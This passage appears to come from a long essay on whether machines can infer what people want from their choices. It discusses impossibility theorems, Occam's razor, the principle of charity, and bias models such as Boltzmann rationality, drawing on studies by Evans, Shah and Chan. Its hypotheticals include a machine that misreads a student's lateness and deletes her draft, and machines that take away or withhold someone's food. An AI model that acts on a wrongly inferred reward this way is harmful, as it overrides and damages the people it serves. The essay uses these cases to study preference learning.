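A student may hate studying and care a lot about her exams, or she may not mind studying and not care about the future at all. Each discount factor implies a different value for studying, and every such pair fits her behaviour equally well.

Magnac and Thesmar prove that an economist can choose any discount factor, any pattern of random variation in tastes, and any present and future values for one option, and exactly one set of values for the other options will then fit the data. They credit the economist Charles Manski with an earlier proof that every model of people who plan ahead has an equivalent in which they ignore the future.

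The explanations for the student's behaviour may still be distinguishable, because they make different predictions about new situations. A prize for good results would make her study more if she cares about the future, but not if she doesn't. But this test assumes that the prize changes only the future value of studying, not how she feels about studying now. Abbring (2020) finds that assumptions of this type, called exclusion restrictions, don't in general determine a single discount factor. Most researchers assume a value instead of estimating one. According to Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), most of the positive results until recently were about recovering people's payoffs when the rest of the model is already known.

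The test also assumes that the student does what is best by her own standards. If we drop that assumption, we can't infer what she wants even from her response to a perfectly designed prize. If she ignores it, she may be indifferent to the future, or she may badly want the prize and keep putting off her work, and her behaviour would be the same in both cases. Economists usually treat impatience as part of what a person wants, while someone worried about her grades might call it a failure to pursue what she wants.

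### Would better predictions help?

We might expect a model that predicted people's choices much more accurately to reveal what they want. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is one of the most ambitious models of this kind. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and used them to train a language model made by Meta. They scored it only on the participants' responses, not the instructions.

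To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the responses these participants actually gave, compared with about 57 per cent for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments (these are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores). It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than the original language model when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, or asked logic questions, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

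In one sample trial from Binz and colleagues, a participant chooses between a certain 3 points and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant takes the 3. They may like certainty enough to give up an average of 0.2 points for it, or they may want as many points as possible and have misjudged which option is worth more on average. An adviser should accept the choice in the first case and correct it in the second. Their model, Centaur, was trained to give a probability for each answer, and this probability can be exactly right in both cases.

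Some critics doubt that Centaur's predictions show how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it doesn't propose any mental mechanism. They think it could learn patterns that no serious theory of the mind would allow, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model works the way their minds do.

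Researchers disagree about how well Centaur imitates people. Binz and colleagues found that it behaved much like people in three experiments when it continued from its own earlier choices. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) likewise describes the output of models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human data.

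Even if Centaur's supporters were right about all of this, the model would not separate preferences from mistakes. A perfect version would give us a person's complete policy, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts with. Better predictions are still useful, because they rule out explanations that don't fit. If Centaur correctly predicted that Clara would take the apple at five whenever her colleagues were away, we could reject any explanation on which she always takes chocolate at five. But we would then need to explain the new pattern, and Theorem 1 would apply to that too.

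### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is alone. In their reading, Clara's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought", so we need a further premise about her planner to get from one to the other.

They also put the point in terms of probability. The probability of Clara's policy given a reward function is the sum of the probabilities of all the planners that would turn that reward function into her policy. We can't get these probabilities from her behaviour. Suppose we consider only the apple lover's and the chocolate lover's explanations, and assume that both tastes are equally common and that giving in at five is twice as common as holding back at noon. Then the odds are two to one that Clara loves apples. Watching her has told us something, since an apple lover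 who held back at noon would have eaten apples all day. But the two-to-one odds come entirely from our assumption about how common the two habits are.

The comparison with Hume is only partly convincing. Whether Clara loves apples is arguably a fact about her, like her blood pressure, even if we can't infer it from her choices. On that view, the theorem shows that one set of facts doesn't determine another, which is common in science and isn't specific to ethics. Hume's point applies more directly when we call her afternoon chocolate a mistake and take it away, because we are then using a standard for how she ought to choose.

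### Did anyone want to do without assumptions?

Critics could object that the theorem refutes a view nobody holds, because nobody proposed to infer preferences without assumptions. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper wrote that the ambiguity was already well known and that existing methods performed well enough despite it. Another pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound on regret. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result is unsurprising if we assume nothing about the planner.

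In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training a machine to learn a reward function from a user's feedback. They don't claim that the approach is sure to succeed, and they list as their first assumption that the machine can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They find this reasonable because most people can learn what others intend, and because machines have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between a cat and a dog.

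The objection is right about the theorem's originality and researchers' intentions, but it doesn't make the assumptions any easier to justify. Existing methods may be good enough for copying a skilled person, as the reviewer claimed, but that helps little if the machine is supposed to correct Clara's choices.

People often succeed at reading each other, which is evidence that preferences can be inferred from behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people manage this only because they already share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. A machine could perhaps learn these assumptions from people who label some choices as mistakes, but it would then be learning from the labellers' judgements as well as from the choices.

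How much this matters depends on how contentious the assumptions have to be. Almost everyone would agree that Clara doesn't dislike everything she chooses, and that is enough to reject the anti-greedy explanation. Deciding whether she gives in at five or holds back at noon takes a more specific assumption about her, and her friends might disagree about it. It would be convenient if a more neutral rule could decide, such as scientists' preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data.

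## Would preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

Every emerald anyone has examined is green. This fits the claim that all emeralds are green, but it also fits the claim that emeralds are green until 2100 and blue from then on. No evidence we could gather today would distinguish the two claims, but nobody worries about this because the first is simpler. Philosophers call the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts *Occam's razor*.

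Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here, and they present this as the surprising part of their work. Some preference for simplicity does seem unavoidable. According to the No Free Lunch theorems in computer science, if all possible worlds are equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. The usual remedy is to assume that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. The theorem that Clara's behaviour fits any reward function is a similar result, so we might expect the same remedy to work. Some explanations of her snack choices also look needlessly complicated, such as the one in which she dislikes whatever she takes and always takes what she dislikes most.

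### Measuring simplicity

To apply the razor to planners and reward functions, we need a measure of simplicity. The standard one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. The first million digits of pi look as random as the coin tosses, but they have low complexity because a short program can calculate them.

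Programmers measure length in bits. The usual way to turn complexity into probability is to treat an explanation as half as likely, before looking at the evidence, for each extra bit. An explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely.

The length also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference is at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but that amount can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for "Clara loves apples and gives in to temptation at five". That explanation would be the simplest, but only because the designer had already decided it was right. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function, take little code.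 How to define a reasonable language in general is still an open problem.

### Bad explanations that cost almost nothing

Suppose a million bits is the length of the shortest program for any planner and reward function that together produce everything Clara does. If we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, we get a program for her behaviour. A few more short instructions can turn this into any of the three degenerate explanations from the last section (greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent). In the indifferent one, the planner just runs the program. In the other two, the reward function runs it to check what Clara would do.

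If these additions take 200 bits, each degenerate explanation is at most 1,000,200 bits long. Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 is the general result that, in a reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour.

Their Proposition 8 covers reversing both the reward function and the planner. One explanation of Clara's choices is that she loves apples and gives in at five. We can reverse its reward function, so that an apple is worth −1 to her instead of 1, while chocolate stays at 0. We can then reverse its planner, so that at noon it picks the snack with the lower reward. The two changes cancel out, so she eats what she ate before. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, and reversing it again gives back the original, so neither can be much longer than the other. But a machine that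 served the reversed reward function would try to keep apples away from her.

We can't simply choose the version with fewer minus signs, because engineers often describe a task by penalties to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. In a language built for penalties, "pick the lowest number" is the shorter instruction, so the reversed pair may be shorter.

### Why the sensible explanation may be longer

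Proposition 7 doesn't rule out that the sensible explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is also the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't even close to the shortest (Conjecture 9). They argue for this without proving it, because nobody can write those human judgements down exactly.

Their main argument is that a sensible explanation has to include a lot of information about people's mistakes. They cite an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose a shopper offers $9 for a box of chocolates after writing down 88, and $4 after writing down 12. Her policy already includes both offers. A sensible explanation must reproduce them and also give the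 value of the chocolates to her, which could be $4, $9 or something in between. It must do this for everything she might buy, and allow for the fact that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If we assume instead that she likes whatever she does, both offers were right, and a single zero is enough to describe the size of her mistakes.

Some short rule might still derive all this information from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt it, because people's judgements about rationality vary widely. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate expected utility theory. Their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the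 other side. So a full account of the shopper's mistakes would also contain information about whoever wrote it, including where they grew up and which arguments they had heard.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. We may underestimate the difficulty because judging other people feels easy. Noticing that someone at a party is bored also feels easy, but writing out the rules for doing it would be very hard.

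### Penalising slow programs

The greedy explanation is short but slow to run. To choose from a menu of fifty dishes, the planner looks up the reward for each dish, and each time the reward function runs the whole program for Clara's behaviour to check whether she would pick it. We might therefore count running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one measure that adds the running time to the length and another that adds only the logarithm of the running time. Neither rules out the indifferent planner, which runs the program for her behaviour once and never uses the rewards. The greedy planner also avoids the penalty if it can read the reward function's code, because it can then find the program inside and run it once.

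Requiring one half of the explanation to be short doesn't help, since the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy one has a very simple planner. If we required both halves to be about equally long, someone could use the indifferent explanation for Clara's mornings and the greedy one for her afternoons. Shorter pairs may meet this requirement, but we have no reason to expect the sensible one to be among them.

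### Could the sensible explanation be the shortest after all?

Conjecture 9 may be false. Every degenerate explanation contains a program for Clara's behaviour, and the shortest such program may be one that describes what she really wants and how she goes about getting it. The degenerate explanations would then consist of the sensible one plus a wrapper, so a search for the shortest program would find the sensible one first. Proposition 7 is consistent with this. The wrapper might add only 200 bits to a million, but if each bit halves the probability, the version without it would be 2^200 times as probable under the razor.

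Something like this is true of a simple chess program. No computer could store a table of its moves in every position, but its code is short. The code assigns points to pieces and searches a few moves ahead, so it contains both a goal and a limited way of pursuing it. If the program loses its queen to a trap that lies beyond its search, anyone who reads the code can see that the search failed and that losing the queen wasn't the goal.

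This makes the arguments for the conjecture look weaker. A sensible explanation of Clara is complicated, but so is her behaviour, and what matters is which takes more code. An explanation can also contain more information without being longer. The rule "start with 1 and keep doubling" is much shorter than a list of its first thousand results, yet we can also use it to work out what would follow 3, which isn't on the list.

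Critics can also object that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by a starting state and a set of laws. We could instead use an empty starting state and a single law that everything happens as it does, or put the whole of history into the starting state and have laws that do nothing. Both versions are easy to build from the real laws and starting state, so both are close to the minimum length. If degenerate explanations prevent us from using the razor to find Clara's wants, they should also prevent us from using it to find the laws of physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

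*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, argues that physics is different. Its example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory, because they make the same predictions. But machines that acted on different explanations of the same behaviour might do very different things. A commenter on the post imagines a machine studying someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. The machine might conclude that the person would rather not need coffee, or that the person's mistake is avoiding heroin, since they would want it after trying it.

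Physicists do have to separate the laws from the starting state when they ask what would have happened if things had begun differently. But they can often check the answer by running an experiment with the same laws and a different starting state. Nobody can run a similar test on Clara, because nobody can give her different wants.

Defenders of the conjecture also admit that two bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions, would exclude the three degenerate explanations. But others almost as bad would take their place, and anyone who kept excluding them would eventually have written out the sensible explanation by hand. The defenders also doubt that people really consist of a planner and a reward function. In their view, we describe Clara this way because it helps us predict or serve her, and no natural fact about her determines where one part ends and the other begins. The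 shortest program for her behaviour might describe brain cells and habits, with no part that corresponds to what she wants. We would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

Nobody has settled this, and we can't just check, because mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for a given output. The critics seem right that the case for Conjecture 9 is weak. But even if the conjecture is false, we could use the razor to find what Clara wants only if her mind is built rather like the chess program, with a goal that we can separate from the search.

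Reversed explanations would remain a problem even then. Critics can point out that any theory has a counterpart in which two errors cancel out, and that this does no harm in other fields. It does no harm there because scientists normally use a theory as a whole. But a machine that helps Clara keeps the reward function and replaces her planner with a better one, so the second error no longer cancels the first.

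### Charity

People still agree much of the time about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions. Philosophers of language have tried to describe such assumptions because they face a similar problem in explaining how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Donald Davidson called this task radical interpretation. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter must simultaneously work out what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes.

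Suppose a stranger shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. The word may mean "lion", or it may mean "gazelle" and the stranger may mistake lions for gazelles. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, the assumption that speakers are mostly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, that a speaker's beliefs largely fit together, and a principle of correspondence, that they largely match the world.

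Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, applied charity to desires as well. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what his brain is made of and how he would move in other circumstances, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer, four of them mainly about language. The other two are *rationalization*, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and Lewis's version of charity, which requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to.

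Rationalization alone wouldn't help much with Clara, because if she likes whatever she does, she has a good reason for all of it. That is believable for two snacks, but it would also mean that if she overpaid for electricity or stepped in front of a bus, she wanted to. Charity rules this out, since she has no reason to want either. It also rules out the explanations that she dislikes everything she chooses or cares about nothing.

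A charitable interpreter can allow for differences between Karl and us. Lewis suggested looking for basic values that would produce roughly our desires if combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires if combined with his beliefs. Even if Karl shares those values, his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel. Elliott stresses in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational, so a charitable interpreter can also accept that Clara sometimes gives in to temptation.

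### What charity adds to simplicity

Williams (2021) argues in *The Metaphysics of Representation* that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most rational. Pautz, in a review of the book, explains what kind of rationality this requires. In his example, an enemy throws a rock at Sally, and she moves out of the way. Presumably she saw it coming and didn't want it to hit her. But perhaps she wanted it to hit her, thought it was flying away, and believed that moving would magically make it turn round.

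In the second story, Sally's beliefs are consistent and her action suits her aim, which philosophers call *structural* rationality. But she lacks *substantive* rationality, because she doesn't respond to the reasons she has. She can see the rock coming, so she has no reason to believe it is flying away, and she has no reason to want the pain. The story resembles the reversed explanation of Clara, because it gives Sally the opposite desire and then changes her beliefs to compensate. Requiring substantive rationality can exclude the story, but requiring only structural rationality can't.

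In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams still uses simplicity to reject interpretations that give Sally bizarre concepts in place of ordinary ones such as "red", with errors that cancel out. He argues that good explanations are simple and use ordinary properties, so someone who thought in bizarre concepts would be a worse reasoner. This is simplicity in Sally's own explanations of what she sees, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann were asking about the length of an observer's description of her. An interpretation that makes her thoughts sensible may need a long description.

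We still can't tell which snack Clara prefers. Pautz notes that Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs, and suggests that some reasons for desires come from feelings such as pleasure and pain. This would explain why Sally has no reason to want a rock to hit her, but it doesn't help with Clara, because apples and chocolate are both pleasant. Whichever she prefers, her tastes are reasonable and she makes one mistake a day, so charity doesn't favour either interpretation.

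### Is charity a value judgement?

Williams's account relies on both the physical facts about a person and facts about when beliefs and actions are justified. Pautz points out that Williams doesn't try to reduce the facts about justification to physical facts. His account therefore fits Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume.

Lewis seems to have thought otherwise. He took his constraints from common sense about how people normally behave, and Elliott quotes a letter in which Lewis calls the distinction between rational and irrational "descriptive!". *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality* (Henderson, 1987) offers another reading that needn't involve values, treating charity as a special case of the principle that we should attribute beliefs and practices we can explain. If psychologists can explain why people expect tails after a run of heads, an interpreter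 may attribute that error as readily as a true belief.

A descriptive principle, such as that most people dislike pain, might be enough for a machine that only has to learn what Clara likes. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis himself called his original problem "unduly individualistic" because it considered Karl apart from others of his kind. But researchers who study what other people want have to interpret them too, and they face the same problem with each person. A description of how people usually choose also doesn't give the machine the standard it needs to call Clara's afternoon chocolate a mistake.

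The standard will depend on somebody's views. Davidson wanted to find each speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", but he added that the interpreter would have to judge what is true and good. Lewis anticipated the complaint that this judgment is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair answer to someone who wants an interpreter with no opinions, but it is less reassuring when the interpreter can act on its opinion by taking the chocolate away. A designer who cares about health may build a machine that interprets a person's choices as those of an apple lover giving in to temptation, while a designer who thinks people diet too much may build one that interprets the same choices as those of a chocolate lover holding back.

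There may be no hidden fact for the designers to disagree about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Lewis was more moderate, assuming that the physical facts settle what Karl wants as far as anything does, and that whatever they leave open has no definite answer. If they leave Clara's tastes open, even someone who knew everything about her brain couldn't say which designer was right.

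## Which assumptions make the inference possible, and what happens when they are wrong?

The designer of a machine that learns what people want has to assume something about how people turn their wants into actions. The impossibility theorem allows for every conceivable planner, meaning every way of turning wants into actions, so a designer can avoid its conclusion by ruling some planners out. She might assume that people always do what is best by their own standards, allow for random slips or a list of known biases, or have the machine learn the biases from data. Weaker assumptions are easier to believe, but they let the machine infer less from the same behaviour.

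### Perfect rationality and random slips

Ben buys a snack from the office vending machine every afternoon, chocolate on 70 per cent of days and an apple on the rest. If he always took what he liked best and his tastes never changed, he would have to like the two snacks equally, which is hard to believe. If he took chocolate every day, we could conclude under the same assumptions that he liked it more, but not how much more.

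For this reason, many researchers assume *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of each option's value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / (the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always picking it.

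With only two options, we can divide one probability by the other:

P(chocolate) / P(apple) = exp(β × (value of chocolate − value of apple))

Taking logarithms gives a gap in value between chocolate and the apple of ln(0.7/0.3) / β. The gap is about 0.85 in favour of chocolate if β is 1, and about 0.42 if β is 2. Ben's predicted choices are the same in both cases, so we can't learn β and the size of the gap separately from these purchases. Chocolate still has the higher value in both cases.

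Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random and assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. It follows that whatever Ben takes more often must be better for him. Many real mistakes don't follow this pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette.

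### The same purchases, the opposite preference

Suppose the chocolate is at eye level and Ben finds it tempting. The temptation adds 1.5 to the pull of the chocolate when he chooses, without changing what the chocolate is worth to him. The logarithm of 0.7/0.3 now equals the gap in value plus 1.5, so the gap is about 0.85 − 1.5, or −0.65. We now infer from the same purchases that Ben prefers the apple.

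| Assumed strength of temptation | Inferred value of chocolate minus apple | How often he would take chocolate without the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.65 | 34% |

Every row predicts that he takes chocolate on 70 per cent of days. If we watched him for another ten years, we would know that percentage more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row was right.

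We can measure the effect of the shelf with an experiment, but we have to assume that seeing the chocolate tempts him and doesn't just remind him that he likes it. Suppose we move the chocolate to the bottom shelf and he now takes it on 34 per cent of days. The position of the chocolate was then worth 1.5. But perhaps seeing the chocolate reminds him how much he enjoys it, and on the bottom shelf he forgets. In that case the original 70 per cent is the better guide to what he likes.

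### Adding biases by name

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's tastes together with their biases and false beliefs. Their imaginary people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut shop.

The bias they studied is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1. Then $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. If the payments are instead 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30 she faces the original choice again and takes the $100.

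Alice sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a donut shop, and she eats there instead. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" because she didn't foresee that she would give in. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in if she walked past the donuts, so she takes a longer route to the café.

Evans and colleagues had a computer consider many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, and work out how probable each was, given the route. It inferred from Alice's route that she either moves very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop on Beth's way is closed, her detour could also mean that she wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was closed, and settled for the café when she found out.

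In another scenario, someone eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the café trip as a random error. The model with hyperbolic discounting, which allows for temptation, gives a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café. That probability rises if we assume from the start that very erratic behaviour is unlikely.

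Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate possible explanations of the same routes, given that the walker knew the streets and had gone to the café before. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Other participants wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most plausible explanations of each route matched theirs. In the scenario with two donut lunches, 54 per cent of 50 participants thought that the walker preferred the café.

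The last figure is weaker support than it looks because its margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. A model that agrees with people's judgements could also share their errors. Evans and colleagues say researchers need another standard for judging such methods.

The model also treats Alice's preference before discounting as her real one. Someone could instead trust the preference she has when the reward is near, and describe her as a donut lover who makes over-ambitious plans. The same two readings are possible for the gambler who locks his account on Monday and regrets it on Saturday.

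A longer list of biases helps only if it contains the right ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produced theirs by altering the standard calculation for a rational planner. Such a planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best thing to do next, averaged over the places where the action might lead. Changing different parts of this calculation gives different biases:

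| Part of the calculation | How the biased person does it | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Picks better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann rationality |
| The chances of each result | Exaggerates the likeliest results, or the best ones | Illusion of control, optimism |
| The size of a reward | Counts losses more heavily than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding rewards over time | Cares only about the most intense moment | Neglect of duration |
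| The weight on the future | Looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

People have many more biases than these, and some of the changes may not be biases. A climber may be right to care far more about ten minutes at the summit than about the two days of walking.

### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when a machine assumes the wrong bias. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that she underestimated how long the work would take. A machine that explained everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

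Perhaps the machine should learn how people plan, without being given a list of biases. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people may well have different biases in different tasks. But it isn't strong enough to rule out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of what their choices suggest and always acts against those wants.

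They tried two ways of ruling this out. In the first, the machine already knew what the person wanted in some tasks, so it could learn how she planned from those and apply this to the rest. In the second, it didn't know what she wanted in any task but assumed that people plan nearly optimally. It started with a model of a perfect planner, then adjusted that model and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

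The test used twelve kinds of simulated people navigating mazes in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. They included naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident navigators, with and without random slips. The machine inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations and used them to plan a route. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward the route collected.

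| How the machine modelled the navigators | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they were perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned how they planned, knowing the rewards in 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Learned how they planned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned how they planned, with neither advantage | 2.6% |

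Assuming that people are nearly rational raised the result from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent. Learning the bias added much less, about 7 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann rationality, or 10 points with the known rewards.

Shah and colleagues concluded that even this gain was small compared with the loss from using an approximate planner. To learn how people plan, they had to represent planning with a neural network, which calculates routes only approximately. When the navigators were perfectly rational, the learned planners collected between 86 and 89 per cent of the reward, while an exact calculation that assumed rationality collected 98.1 per cent.

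Their full results favour learning more than this comparison does. The exact calculation did also beat the learned planners with biased navigators, as long as the navigators made no random slips. Biased navigators often reach the best square, and a machine that identifies that square can do well without modelling how they got there. But with Boltzmann-rational navigators, the exact calculation collected only 8.7 per cent, so a fixed assumption can work very well for one kind of person and fail for another. Over all twelve kinds of navigator, the exact calculation averaged 71.9 per cent, which is worse than either of the successful learning methods.

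The version with known rewards would also be hard to use on real people. If we paid them to play a game and assumed that they wanted the money, some would still play for fun or to finish early, and we would mistake those aims for faults in their planning.

### Would unlimited data help?

Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that removing the limits on data and computing power would leave the main difficulty in place. Even if we knew everything a person would do in any situation and had unlimited computing power, he argued, it would still be hard to work out roughly what she wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem.

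A perfect model of a person's behaviour would reproduce her mistakes, so a machine meant to help her do better also needs a model of human error. We could choose a simple one, such as Boltzmann rationality, but we know it is false. If we let the model of error become as complicated as people are, it can fit any behaviour regardless of what they want, and we can no longer infer what they want from what they choose.

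In Shah and colleagues' mazes, a machine that learned planning and rewards together from scratch inferred rewards that were almost worthless. It still predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfectly rational navigator's moves in new mazes, compared with only 63.6 per cent when it started from a perfect planner.

Christiano's argument leaves open the possibility that we can learn what people want. The mazes suggest that a rough assumption about human competence may be enough to learn most of it. But we have to supply that assumption ourselves rather than infer it from the data, so the important question is how accurate it needs to be.

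### When mistakes make behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues found that irrational people's choices often reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational people's choices do. A perfectly rational Ben would take chocolate every day whether he liked it slightly more than an apple or a hundred times more. A Boltzmann-rational Ben would take it on 52 per cent of days if the gap in value were 0.1 and on 88 per cent if it were 2, so how often he took the apple would show how strongly he preferred chocolate.

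Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible reward functions, there are situations with just two actions in which a rational person's behaviour gives no information about which reward function is hers, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it exactly. The result assumes that the observer knows the exact probability that the person will choose each action, which in practice would take a great many observations.

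They found a similar effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars however much she cares about speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes going fast may leave the road to overtake. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver was planning had to work out which of four reward functions she had. The observer gave the right one an average probability of about 50 per cent for the short-sighted driver and about 25 per cent, no better than guessing, for the far-sighted one. These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores.

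In small, randomly generated environments, every bias tested except loss aversion could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The paper suggests training people to act irrationally when demonstrating a task to a robot.

Uncertainty about the facts can help in a similar way, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which analyses yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients who may have a disease. If every patient is obviously ill or obviously well, all doctors will decide alike. Borderline cases show how she weighs missing a case against treating someone needlessly. If she starts treating once the chance of disease reaches 10 per cent, she must count a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. The paper also gives conditions under which an observer can recover this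 trade-off exactly even when the doctor's decisions aren't optimal.

All these benefits depend on interpreting the mistakes correctly. An observer who doesn't know the driver is short-sighted will misread her swerve off the road.

### How wrong can the model be?

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and how people actually choose. Chan and colleagues measured its effect by having a machine assume Boltzmann rationality when the simulated people had other biases. In some cases the machine would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. One short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a larger one further away. The machine assumed she had compared the two, so it concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

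They also found that the machine could often do much better with a roughly correct model. If the model included the right type of bias, the bias's strength usually didn't have to be exact. Even a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness led to better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour leads to a large error in the inferred reward. The paper measures the model's error by its *divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability. Theorem 2 applies wherever actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a brake pedal. For any model, any set of observations and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person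 whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

One can construct such a person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions the observer recorded. Suppose the observer saw a driver brake 31.7 metres before a junction. We can imagine a driver who is unusually likely to brake at exactly 31.7 metres if she wants one thing, but not if she wants another. This quirk barely affects her driving overall, but it completely changes what the observer should conclude from that one measurement. Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points that someone happens to observe.

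Theorem 3 gives a better result for people whose behaviour depends smoothly on what they want. It assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action becomes steadily less probable as we move away from the reward that best explains it, at a rate measured by a constant *c*. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/*c* times the average divergence. Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the person's beliefs about how the world works, or to the difference between her patience and the patience we assume.

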